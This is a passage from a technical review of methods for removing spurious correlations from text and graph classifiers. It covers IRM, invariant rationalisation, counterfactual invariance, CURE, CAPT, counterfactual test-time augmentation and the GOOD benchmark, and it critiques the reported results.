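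In the two-feature example, the penalty is weak when the gap between environments is small. For the pooled spurious-only classifier, the derivative in each environment is proportional to that environment's distance from the average, so the penalty is proportional to the square of the gap. At the original gap of 0.10, the invariant classifier has the lower objective once λ exceeds 18.6. The threshold is 4.6 at a gap of 0.20 and 464 at a gap of 0.02. With λ = 100, the spurious-only classifier would still have the lower objective if the gap were below about 0.04. Naturally occurring sources that differ only slightly would therefore need a very large λ, which also magnifies sampling noise when data are finite.

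The second experiment varied label noise. Wrong labels weaken the relation between the text and the label but leave the inserted words as reliable as before, because the words follow the noisy label. OOD accuracy for the label-generated shortcut changed as follows when the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 25% (figures from the search, with λ = 100):

| Dataset | ERM, no noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, no noise | IRM, 25% noise |
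|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41.2% | 6.1% | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| AG News | 80.7% | 30.9% | 73.3% | 80.5% |
| IMDB | 51.6% | 7.5% | 68.5% | 73.8% |

These figures support Grunenwald and colleagues' conclusion that IRM relies on a noisy stable signal over a cleaner unstable one, but they also show that much of IRM's advantage depends on the label noise. With correct labels on AG News, ERM beat IRM by seven points even though the shortcut was completely reversed, because the articles predict their category well enough that ERM makes little use of the inserted colour words. This fits IRM's modest gains on SNLI, where the labels had no added noise and the text predicted them better than the shortcut did.

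### Gender in biographies

Bias in Bios contains about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. The classifier is not given the gender but can infer it from names and pronouns, so researchers do not have to insert this shortcut themselves. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and sampled training environments in which 99% or 80% of the people had their profession's usual gender, and a test set in which nobody did. A quarter of the training labels were wrong, and the penalty weight λ was 1,000.

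Across ten pairs of professions, mean OOD accuracy rose from 43.35% to 78.78%, and every pair improved. The gain was larger for the five pairs whose biographies have similar average vectors, such as physician and nurse (28.3% to 72.3%), than for the five most different, such as rapper and nurse (58.4% to 85.3%). Gender is more useful to ERM when the professions are hard to tell apart. For the closest pair, attorney and paralegal, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% of random guessing.

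With six professions from different fields, ERM alone reached 70.6% on the reversed test set, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed gender. That was a single run, but it again suggests that the size of the problem depends on how well the rest of the text predicts the label.

### Actors' names and a measure that can cancel

The film reviews with inserted actors' names, called ActorCorr, test a shortcut that already has a meaning for the pretrained encoder. In one training environment the inserted name always matches the sentiment, and in the other it does so 85% of the time. Grunenwald and colleagues test each review as it is, with the matching name and with the misleading name. Their measure of sensitivity to the misleading name, the Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change (ACAC), is

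ACAC = ½ (G_neg + G_pos),

where G_neg is the accuracy on unmodified negative reviews minus the accuracy on the same reviews with "Morgan Freeman" inserted, and G_pos is the corresponding difference for positive reviews with "Adam Sandler". A gap of zero means that the name made no difference to accuracy in that class.

| Method | OOD accuracy | ACAC | G_neg | G_pos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.739 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.151 |
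| IRM, λ = 10 | 0.745 | 0.146 | 0.179 | 0.114 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.134 | 0.031 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.124 | −0.001 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 0.704 | 0.049 | 0.148 | −0.051 |

At λ = 100, ACAC falls from 0.186 to 0.049 while OOD accuracy falls from 0.739 to 0.704. Part of the fall in ACAC is an artefact, because the two gaps have opposite signs and partly cancel. A misleading name still lowers accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but raises it by 5.1 points on positive ones. The mean absolute gap is 0.100 at λ = 100 and 0.063 at λ = 75, so the stronger penalty is worse by that measure.

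Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the encoder associates the two names with sentiment to different degrees. The signs are consistent with either name making the classifier more likely to answer "positive" at λ = 100. This lowers accuracy on negative reviews and raises it on positive ones. ACAC cannot detect the shift, because a shift of equal size in both classes adds as much to one gap as it subtracts from the other.

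The OOD accuracy in the table has a similar weakness. It pools the three versions of the reviews, so ERM's gains from matching names offset much of its losses from misleading ones. IRM with λ = 100 raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with misleading names, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unmodified reviews. The unmodified reviews contain no inserted name, so the penalty probably also reduced the model's reliance on useful evidence of sentiment.

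*DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term over-invariance for this kind of loss, in which a model keeps only a subset of the invariant features that predicts the training labels as well as the full set but does worse elsewhere. In the paper's simulation, networks trained with IRMv1 and V-REx responded much more strongly to some invariant features than to others. This is weak evidence against the penalties themselves, because several of the simulated features determine the label almost perfectly on their own. A network trained with ERM could therefore neglect the rest too, but the main comparison does not include an ERM-trained network.

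### What a frozen encoder leaves out

A fully trainable encoder might memorise tens of thousands of noisy labels and so make the IRMv1 penalty ineffective, but a linear layer on fixed vectors cannot. IRM improved Dranker and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models by between 1.5 and 4.3 points on misleading examples, far less than most of the gains with frozen DistilBERT. But the two sets of experiments also differ in label noise, tasks and test data, so fine-tuning may not be the main reason for the smaller gains. Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully fine-tuned transformers to later work. None of the experiments described here involved a generative language model, and Peyrard and colleagues warn that large models may behave differently from the small ones they trained.

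Grunenwald and colleagues also did not compare IRM with methods that use information about groups or hard examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-performing group and needs to know which group each example belongs to. JTT first trains an ordinary model and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. This comparison matters because building the environments already required knowledge of the shortcut, since sampling biographies at 99% and 80% depends on knowing each person's gender. The same knowledge could be used to apply label weights like SCILL's, 0.5/0.895 = 0.56 for the usual-gender biographies and 0.5/0.105 = 4.76 for the others, and gender would then no longer help an ordinarily trained model predict the label. IRM would have a clear advantage over this reweighting if the environments came with the data and nobody had identified the shortcut in advance, but these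 experiments do not test that case.

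## Selecting and editing words to remove shortcuts from text

An invariance penalty changes only the weight a classifier gives to each feature. Other methods change the text the classifier reads by hiding or rewriting words. Someone who has identified a shortcut can hide or rewrite the words directly. Otherwise, a network must learn which words to hide, and it needs environment labels to learn this.

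### Choosing the words a classifier may read

Invariant rationalisation selects part of a text and predicts from that part alone, as CIGA's featurizer does with graphs. A method that selects the passage Z with the highest mutual information I(Y; Z) with the label Y can pick a shortcut. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a beer review whose writer gave the smell a high score. One sentence describes the smell (earth, grass and lemon peel), another calls the palate similar, and the last sums up the beer as funky, earthy and easy to drink. All three predict the smell score, so the method could select any of them, but only the first is about smell.

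Chang and colleagues therefore add a condition:

maximise I(Y; Z) over short, continuous passages Z,
such that Y is independent of E given Z

In other words, the environment must add nothing to a prediction that already uses the passage. The beer's brand can serve as the environment, because some brands are better in smell and others in taste. Three networks enforce the condition: a selector that chooses the passage, a predictor that reads only the passage, and a second predictor that also reads the environment label. If the predictors' losses are L and L_E, the selector minimises

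L + λ·(L − L_E)

while each predictor minimises its own loss. A gap between the losses means that the passage's relation to the label differs between environments.

Suppose the two features of the running example are two words, and the selector makes the same choice in every text. An ideal predictor that sees only the spurious word has a loss of 0.610 bits without the environment label and 0.595 with it. One that sees only the invariant word has a loss of 0.811 bits either way. The selector therefore picks only the invariant word if λ is above 14, or above 24 if the passage has room for both words. IRMv1 kept a small weight on the spurious feature at every finite λ, but the selector drops the spurious word completely above the threshold because it can only keep or drop a word.

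The gap can be very small. In a numerical example by Chang and colleagues, the smell sentence causes the score, and the score causes the summary. For one brand, half the smell sentences are favourable, and both the smell sentence and the summary match the score 90% of the time. For another brand, 60% of the smell sentences are favourable. The probability of a high score given a favourable smell sentence is still 0.9, but given a favourable summary it rises to 0.926. If the brands are equally common, the summary's gap is only 0.0017 bits, which could easily go undetected in a thousand reviews.

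This example also depends on the direction of causation. If reviewers choose a score first and then write the smell sentence to match, the relation between the sentence and the score also changes with the brand, as it does for the genre words in plot summaries, and the condition rejects the right sentence. Chang and colleagues prove that the causal passage minimises the loss in the worst possible test environment, but their proof assumes the causal diagram. The method would also fail if the passage included the brand's name, because the second predictor would then have no advantage over the first.

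The predictors receive only the selected words, which avoids the leak in CIGA's default setting, where the classifier received vectors computed from the whole graph. Some leakage is still possible because the selector receives the whole review, so its choice of passage can depend on words it leaves out. Chang and colleagues report that their passages generalise better and agree better with human judgement than those chosen by mutual information alone. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same three networks to toxic comments.

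### What an edit should leave unchanged

A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can edit it and see whether the prediction changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this test into a definition. Let A be the suspect attribute, such as the hospital that produced a medical note, and let X(a) be the text as it would have been if A had the value a. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

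f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

In the hospital example, Feder and colleagues hold the diagnosis fixed and ask what the note would have looked like at another hospital. Nobody observes both versions of the note, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in the observed data, and penalise a predictor for violating them. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

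Let W be the part of the text that A does not affect, which is all that an invariant predictor can use. In the medical case the label causes the text, because the physician writes the note after making the diagnosis. The diagnosis determines W and is more common at some hospitals than at others. W and A are therefore connected only through the label, and fixing the label breaks the connection:

**Label causes text:** f(X) is independent of A given Y.

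For the opposite direction, consider readers who vote on whether a book review is helpful after reading it. Suppose the shop's departments differ in the style of their reviews (A) and in how generously their readers vote, while the quality of the argument (W) is the same across departments. The diagram is W → Y ← department → A. Two arrows meet at Y, so W and A are independent as long as nobody fixes Y:

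**Text causes label:** f(X) is independent of A.

This second condition assumes that the association between A and Y comes from confounding. If it comes from selection on A and Y instead, fixing Y is again the right choice, as long as A has no effect on the label.

Enforcing the wrong condition can rule out every useful predictor. In the two-feature example, the label causes both features, so the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label but correlated when the label is not fixed. The invariant feature therefore fails the unconditional condition. Apart from constants, only functions of whether the features agree satisfy it, and agreement is equally common for both labels, so none of these predictors does better than chance. Satisfying the condition also does not guarantee invariance, because every edit of the spurious feature would flip the output of a predictor based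 on agreement. Veitch and colleagues accordingly describe their penalty as a way to achieve "(partial)" counterfactual invariance.

The opposite mistake does similar damage. Suppose half the book reviews are well argued and, independently, half come from a generous department and the rest from a strict one. Half the votes depend only on the argument and the other half only on the department. Among reviews voted helpful, all those from the strict department are well argued, but only two-thirds of those from the generous one are. A predictor that uses only the argument therefore fails the conditional condition, and the only functions of argument and department that satisfy it are constants. With richer text, some useful predictors would satisfy the condition, but the penalty would still push the classifier away from the right one.

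### Words that deserve some weight

Full invariance also assumes that the attribute has no effect on the label. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the counterexample of "8/10" in a film review. A classifier that relies on the rating goes wrong when the rest of the review is clearly negative, but the rating is useful evidence when the rest is ambiguous. They propose estimating how much the rating affects the label and training the classifier to give it that much influence.

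Let T be 1 if the text contains the rating and 0 otherwise, let X be the rest of the text, and let g(X, T) be the expected label. The effect is the average of g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) over all texts. A classifier trained on biased data tends to overestimate this effect, because positive reviews contain both high ratings and other praise. A standard correction uses the classifier's errors:

effect = (1/n) Σ [g(Xᵢ, 1) − g(Xᵢ, 0)] + (1/n) Σ αᵢ·(Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ, Tᵢ))

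The weight αᵢ is 1/P(T=1|Xᵢ) for a text with the word and −1/P(T=0|Xᵢ) for a text without it, so unusual combinations count most. But if a word has a probability of 0.01 in some text, its weight there is 100, and a few such texts can dominate the estimate. Bansal and Sharma avoid the division by training a network to output α directly, minimising the average of

α(X, T)² − 2·(α(X, 1) − α(X, 0))

The learned weight for the word "kill" in online comments was about 1.8 when the rest of the comment made the word likely, and about 6.1 when it did not. The method was tested by inserting a word with a known effect of 0.5 into comments. In one setting where few comments broke the usual pairing of word and content, the average error with BERT was 0.015, compared with 0.174 for the uncorrected estimate and 0.314 for the version that divides by estimated probabilities.

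The next step is to add an edited copy of each training text in which the word is present if it was absent, and absent if it was present. The copy's label is more likely to differ from the original's if the estimated effect is large. With an effect of zero the label always stays the same, which aims at full invariance. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent on film reviews that contain a rating:

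| Training | All reviews | Negative, high rating | Positive, low rating | Mean of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.0 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 56.3 |
| Rating removed from the text | 78.7 | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.8 |
| Edited copies, estimated effect | 89.4 | 15.3 | 43.3 | 63.4 |
| Edited copies, zero effect | 89.3 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 68.0 |

Deleting the rating lowers overall accuracy by ten points, so the rating helps predict sentiment in data where the two usually match. But assuming a zero effect gives the same overall accuracy as using the estimated effect, and does better on the unusual reviews. The only evidence for enforcing a partial effect is a gain of about one point on comments containing "kill", where overall accuracy is 79.7% with the estimated effect and 78.9% with zero. Neither version comes close to removing the shortcut from the film reviews, as the results for negative reviews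 with high ratings show.

An accurate estimate of a word's effect can also be the wrong training target, because it reflects the labels that annotators gave. In the toxicity data, the estimated effect was 22 points for "gay" and 15 for "racist". Training the classifier to match the effect for "gay" would teach it the annotators' prejudice. Bansal and Sharma use such estimates to detect annotator bias, and recommend setting the effect to zero where fairness requires it.

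### Shortcuts spread over a topic

A shortcut may involve many words. If most restaurant reviews that discuss food are positive, a classifier may treat the topic as a sign of approval. Deleting "pizza" does not fix this, because words like "lasagna" and "crust" still reveal the topic. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) remove the topic from the text's vector. This requires a topic label for every training text, which GPT-4o supplies, although they call the method unsupervised.

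CURE first trains a classifier to predict the topic from the vector x that a frozen language model computes. A second network, the extractor, turns x into a new vector x_c from which the topic classifier should do no better than guess. A third network tries to rebuild x from x_c. The extractor minimises

KL(predicted topics, uniform distribution) + λ·‖rebuilt x − x‖²

where KL measures how far the topic predictions are from uniform. The last step trains a small network ψ so that ψ(x) and ψ(x_c) point in similar directions, using the loss

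max(0, 1 − cos(ψ(x), ψ(x_c)) − M)

The two vectors must point in the same direction when M = 0, but a cosine of 0.7 is enough when M = 0.3. The sentiment classifier takes ψ(x) as input. Users who expect the same bias in deployment can instead use a loss that pushes the two vectors apart to strengthen the shortcut.

The extractor's two training objectives conflict. If the third network could rebuild x exactly, x_c would contain everything in x, including the topic. The extractor only has to mislead one topic classifier, so the topic may remain in x_c in a form that this classifier cannot detect. Kocak and colleagues take convergence in training as evidence that the two objectives are compatible, but it is equally consistent with the topic remaining in such a form. In their experiments, removing the rebuilding objective lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp from 91.5% to 79.8%, probably because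 the extractor discarded useful content along with the topic.

The OOD accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Language model | IMDB: ERM | IMDB: CURE | Yelp: ERM | Yelp: CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.7 | 84.0 | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| MPNet | 79.3 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | 78.8 | 83.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |

The gains are consistent but mostly around two points. The ten-point F1 improvement that Kocak and colleagues highlight is for RoBERTa on IMDB. The other two models gained one or two points on the same data.

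It is also unclear whether the gains come from removing shortcuts. The training texts cover the topics that best predict sentiment, and the OOD texts cover those that predict it least. If a model has learned to associate food with praise, that association will rarely cause errors on reviews about other topics. Negative reviews about food would directly test whether the model relies on it. CURE also improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.3 points on test data with the same bias as the training data, where only removing a useful shortcut should not improve accuracy.

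### Replacing names with random letters

In some tasks, the researcher knows that a whole class of words should not affect the answer. For example, whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on what the premises are about. Gui and Ji (2025) use this fact in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* to reduce the effect of associations that a language model learned before fine-tuning.

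These associations are easy to measure on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. GPT-4o-mini answered 83.5% correctly when the problems agreed with common sense, 78.0% when the names were random strings, and 61.3% when Gui and Ji swapped the names so that the problems no longer agreed with common sense.

Their method, CAPT, rewrites each problem before it reaches the model. GPT-4o-mini identifies the events and replaces them with placeholders, and a program then assigns a random capital letter to each. "Husbands set the alarm" might become "K = 1". The letters carry no associations relevant to the problem, and the random assignment prevents fine-tuning from creating new ones. CAPT rewrites problems the same way at test time.

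Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on worked solutions to the common-sense problems. The table shows accuracy on PrOntoQA in per cent:

| Training data | Method | Common-sense names | Swapped names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| 100 examples | CAPT | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| 90% of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
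| 90% of the data | CAPT | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

When names were swapped, more data barely helped ordinary fine-tuning but improved CAPT by over ten points. Gui and Ji say CAPT lowers scores on common-sense problems by no more than 3%. That is true with the full data, but the drop was 12 points with 100 examples.

On CLadder, a set of questions about causal inference, CAPT seems to help for a different reason. With 100 examples, it raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.0% on common-sense questions and from 68.9% to 78.0% on swapped ones. Ordinary fine-tuning did no worse on the swapped questions than on the common-sense ones, so there was little sign of a shortcut to remove. Uniform symbols probably make the task easier to learn from few examples. With the full data, CAPT scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on both sets.

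The impossibility result for pooled data also applies to CAPT, and Gui and Ji acknowledge that generalisation needs outside information. They supply it by assuming that names are irrelevant to the answer. A similar assumption would not work for sentiment analysis, because replacing "dull" with a letter would remove evidence of the sentiment.

### Averaging over edited versions

Anyone who can name a shortcut and list its possible values can also correct a trained model without retraining it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have another language model write a version x_s of the input for every value s of the shortcut. They then average the original model's predicted probabilities m(x_s):

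f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x)·m(x_s)

The average includes every version of the text, regardless of which value the original had. If the weights w_s also do not depend on the original value, then neither does the final prediction.

The choice of weights affects the result. In the two-feature example, let the invariant feature be +1. A model trained on the pooled data gives a positive label a probability of 0.944 if the spurious feature is +1 and 0.346 if it is −1. Equal weights give 0.645, the same figure as the backdoor formula gave earlier, but the best invariant prediction is 0.75. Among training examples whose invariant feature is +1, the spurious feature is +1 in 67.5% of cases, and these proportions are the correct weights:

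0.675 × 0.944 + 0.325 × 0.346 = 0.75

The general rule works in the same way. Let W be the content of the text that bears on the label, and S the shortcut. By the law of total probability,

P(Y=1 | W) = Σ_s P(S=s | W)·P(Y=1 | W, S=s)

so the optimal weight is P(S=s | W) in the training data. Matton and colleagues prove that the resulting average is the shortcut-invariant predictor with the lowest risk, under these assumptions:

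- The label generates W, and W and S are independent given the label.
- Only the association between S and the label changes between training and test, so the class proportions stay the same.
- The model's predicted probabilities match those of the training distribution.
- The editor changes S without changing W, and its edited texts could have occurred in the training data.

The training data are usually unavailable at test time, so the weights have to come from elsewhere. A language model also assigns a probability to any text, and Matton and colleagues propose using each version's share of the total:

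w_s(x) = P(x_s) / Σ P(x_s′), summed over all values s′

This also assumes that the model's probability for a text equals the text's probability in the training data, and that the edited versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. The probability of x_s is P(W, S=s)·P(x_s | W, S=s). Under the second assumption, the last factor is the same for every s, so it cancels and leaves P(S=s | W).

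A clumsy edit can easily violate the second assumption. Suppose the male and female versions of a biography should have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the editor gives the female version one extra, unusual word whose probability is 0.01, that version's weight falls to about 0.003.

Equal weights avoid this risk, and they still rank the examples correctly. On a log-odds scale, the model's prediction for x_s is the invariant prediction plus a constant that depends only on s:

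log P(S=s | Y=1) − log P(S=s | Y=0)

With any fixed set of weights, the average therefore rises whenever the invariant prediction rises, so the ROC-AUC is optimal, although the probabilities may be too high or too low. In the two-feature example, the probability of 0.645 is too low but still gives a positive label.

Select-CTTA, the combined method, uses the model's own probabilities as weights by default. It switches to equal weights if any of three tests on unlabelled data shows that editing the shortcut hardly changes the predictions, that one value almost always receives most of the weight, or that the weights do not vary with the predicted class as the shortcut implies they should.

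Matton and colleagues tested six models with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model judges whether a mathematical solution is correct, and the shortcut is a closing sentence with the user's opinion. The other uses the attorney and paralegal biographies from Bias in Bios, with gender as the shortcut. One value of the shortcut accompanied 95% of one class and 5% of the other in training, and the test data reversed this. The table gives ROC-AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5. Fine-tuning covered either every token or only the label:

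| Method | Maths, all tokens | Biographies, all tokens | Maths, label only | Biographies, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited input | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Weights from the model | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

Consistent with the theory, weights from the model help when fine-tuning has taught the model the distribution of the texts, and hurt when it has learned only to predict labels. On biographies with all-token fine-tuning, the weights mainly improve calibration. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.051 with these weights and 0.176 with equal ones. Without fine-tuning, Select-CTTA raised the ROC-AUC from 0.113 to 0.609 on maths, but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on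 biographies.

Both shortcuts were easy to edit. In the maths task, deleting the opinion gave 0.659 and 0.662, so most of the gain came without averaging. Claude Opus, a far more capable model than those tested, made the gender edits. The method also removes any real effect of the attribute, so it would discard the useful part of "8/10" along with the shortcut.

### Shortcuts in sentence structure

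Replacing words one at a time cannot remove a shortcut that lies in the sentence's pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions usually follow one template, a model may answer any question that follows that template as if it were about geography.

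To test this, they fine-tuned the OLMo-2 models on pairs such as Paris and France, using a separate template for each kind of relation. They then changed the wording, or used the template of a relation from another domain. The version with seven billion parameters had these accuracies:

| Test wording | Original domain's template | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.92 | 0.51 |
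| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Replacing words with synonyms or even antonyms made almost no difference, while changing the template lowered scores by about 40 points or more. The 13-billion-parameter model showed similar drops, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

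However, syntax alone cannot explain these results, since accuracy fell to 0.22 with random words that kept the same sequence of parts of speech. The training design also encouraged reliance on the template, because Shaib and colleagues worded every relation as a neutral association so that its meaning would not reveal the domain. This left the template and the names as the main clues to the answer.

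Shaib and colleagues' evidence is weaker for models they did not fine-tune themselves. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2's accuracy with synonyms was 0.85 for "in-domain" templates and 0.48 for the rest, and GPT-4o's was 0.69 and 0.36. But a template counted as in-domain only if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, so this selection produced some of the difference. OLMo-2 also scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words on in-domain templates. By the researchers' criteria, this pattern suggests that OLMo-2 relies more on particular words than on syntax. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that the model had trained on these templates.

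When a template does act as a shortcut, most of the edits described above would leave it in place. CAPT replaces the events in a sentence but keeps the surrounding frame, and swapping "he" for "she" does not change the structure. Averaging over edited versions could work if the editor rewrote each question in several structures, but someone would first have to suspect that the template is a shortcut. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying the syntax within each domain of the training data, which weakens the association between syntax and domain before a model can learn it.

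## Checking whether the spurious feature has been removed

Checking whether a method has removed a shortcut requires separate measures of three things: whether the prediction changes when the spurious feature changes, whether the selected words or edges contain the cause of the label, and whether the spurious feature can still be decoded from the model's internal vectors. Researchers usually infer removal from higher OOD accuracy, which does not distinguish between them.

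### Higher accuracy with the same shortcut

Suppose a sentiment classifier follows the actor's name in 60% of reviews and the reviewer's opinion in the other 40%, where it reads the opinion correctly 70% of the time. In the test data, the name matches the sentiment in only 20% of reviews. A better text encoder then raises the 70% to 90% and changes nothing else:

| | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
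| OOD accuracy | 40% | 48% |
| Accuracy where the name matches the sentiment | 88% | 96% |
| Accuracy where the name is misleading | 28% | 36% |
| Predictions that change when someone swaps the name | 60% | 60% |

OOD accuracy rises by eight points, although the classifier relies on the name as much as before. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting group, the reviews with a misleading name, also rises by eight points, so it needs to be compared with accuracy on the matching group. The accuracy gap between the two groups stays at 60 points because 60% of predictions still follow the name.

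The gap is a fair measure only if the two groups are equally hard. In Dranker and colleagues' natural language inference experiments, the conflicting pairs seemed harder for other reasons. Swapping the name within the same review avoids this problem, as long as one counts every changed prediction, because a signed average can hide changes that cancel out, as it did for the actors' names.

For a method that selects part of a graph, the corresponding measures are recall, the share of the causal edges that it keeps, and precision, the share of the kept edges that are causal. In the 13-edge graph of a house joined to a hexagon, a selector that keeps the whole house and three hexagon edges has 100% recall and 67% precision. Keeping all 13 edges also gives 100% recall, so recall means little without precision. Both measures require knowing which edges are causal, which in practice limits them to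 artificial graphs. Neither measure shows which of the kept edges the classifier uses.

### Decodable features and used features

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict the spurious feature from the model's frozen vectors. Its accuracy needs a baseline, which is the accuracy a probe can reach from the invariant feature alone. In the pooled two-feature data, the invariant and spurious features agree 67.5% of the time, so this baseline is 67.5%. In data where the two features are independent, it is 50%.

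A probe measures what the vectors contain, but the prediction depends on how the final layer uses them. Suppose the vector is (X₁, X₂), where X₂ is the spurious feature, and the final layer has weights (1, 0). A probe recovers X₂ perfectly, yet changing X₂ never changes the prediction. In the experiments with a frozen DistilBERT, ERM and IRM used the same vectors, so any probe must score the same for both, yet IRM relied much less on the inserted words.

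A probe can fail even when the representation still contains the spurious feature. If the vector is (X₁, X₁X₂) and the two features are independent, a linear probe for X₂ does no better than chance, but multiplying the two coordinates recovers X₂ exactly. A successful probe is a useful warning, because later training a new final layer on biased data could bring the shortcut back.

### What the GOOD benchmark changes

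Much of the independent evidence on graph methods comes from *GOOD*, a benchmark by Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) with 11 datasets. It separates covariate shift, where the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, from concept shift, where P(Y|X) changes.

Its Motif dataset joins motifs to bases as SPMotif does, and the label is again the motif. In the covariate version of the "base" split, the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, the validation graphs have stars, and the test graphs have paths. The base never predicts the label, so it is not a spurious feature in the sense used here. This version tests whether a network can still identify the motif when the base is unfamiliar. In the concept version, the base is a shortcut. Each motif appears with a particular base 99%, 97% or 95% of the time, depending on the training environment, and the association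 disappears in the test data.

ERM's accuracy fell from 92.6% on familiar data to 68.7% on the covariate test, and from 92.0% to 81.4% on the concept test. A network that always predicted from the base would score about 33% on the concept test, so ERM was mostly recognising the motif. Yet papers on shortcut removal often report the covariate test as their main result.

GOOD gives IRM and V-REx real environment labels, which the CIGA experiments did not. Even so, IRM had the best OOD result on only 3 of 34 splits. Gui and colleagues attribute this to invariance being difficult to achieve in non-linear settings, but the design of the splits probably contributes. In the covariate version of Motif, the base has no relation to the label in any environment, so IRM has no unstable relation to detect. In the concept version, Gui and colleagues kept the training environments similar to preserve a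 strong association, so the environments differ by at most four percentage points. The IRMv1 penalty on a shortcut shrinks with the square of that difference.

For real data, the splits rest on the assumption that a feature such as a molecule's size or scaffold (its core structure) does not determine the label. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) objects that GOOD's shifts can be implemented properly only on synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features. The objection seems fair for scaffolds, since a molecule's scaffold may well affect whether it inhibits HIV. If so, splitting by scaffold changes part of the cause as well as any spurious features.

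### CIGA and DisC in later comparisons

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization*, compare their method, PrunE, with 15 others. The table shows accuracy for the covariate splits of Motif and ROC-AUC for EC50, a set of drug data split by laboratory assay, all in per cent:

| Method | Motif, base | Motif, size | EC50, assay |
|---|---|---|---|
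| ERM | 68.66 ± 4.25 | 51.74 ± 2.88 | 64.93 ± 6.25 |
| DropEdge | 45.08 ± 4.46 | 45.63 ± 4.61 | 73.79 ± 4.06 |
| DisC | 51.08 ± 3.08 | 50.39 ± 1.15 | 61.94 ± 7.76 |
| CIGA | 68.71 ± 10.9 | 49.14 ± 8.34 | 74.94 ± 1.91 |
| AIA | 72.91 ± 5.62 | 55.85 ± 7.98 | 76.01 ± 1.18 |
| PrunE | 91.48 ± 0.40 | 66.53 ± 8.55 | 78.01 ± 0.42 |

Only the EC50 column contains new runs of the older methods. For Motif, Yao and colleagues took ERM's scores from GOOD and those of CIGA and DisC from *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Sui, Wu and colleagues, 2022). That paper introduced AIA, which generates altered training graphs while trying to preserve their stable part. It lists CIGA at 66.43 ± 11.31 on the base split, but Yao and colleagues list 68.71. The lower figure puts CIGA two points below ERM instead of 0.05 above it. Neither difference means much, because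 with a spread of 11 points the standard error would be over three points even with ten runs.

CIGA's large gain on its own artificial benchmark did not carry over to either covariate split of Motif. Its results were mixed on the concept splits, which are a better test of shortcut removal. It scored 81.7% on Motif's base concept split, level with ERM. On HIV molecules whose size predicted the label in training, it reached a ROC-AUC of 73.6%, compared with 63.3% for ERM.

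On EC50, CIGA beat ERM by ten points. DropEdge, which deletes random edges during training, beat ERM by almost nine, and a method that perturbs node features matched CIGA. So most of the improvement does not seem to require finding a causal subgraph.

DisC's poor result on the base split may be due to its spurious branch learning the motif. That branch learns whichever feature predicts the label most easily, and in this split only the motif predicts the label. The reweighting would then steer the causal branch away from the motif.

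PrunE and CIGA share two authors, Tongliang Liu and Yongqiang Chen, so the EC50 run is not an independent replication of CIGA. However, Chen's involvement makes a careless run less likely, because Chen is the first author of the CIGA paper.

### Causal edges that selectors drop

Yao and colleagues examined which edges GSAT, CIGA and AIA selected on the base split of Motif. (GSAT looks for the smallest subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction.) They ranked each graph's edges by the selector's score and took the highest-ranked ones, 1.5 times as many as the motif has (nine for a house). All three methods left some motif edges out of this set and ranked some base edges high. PrunE kept more of the motif.

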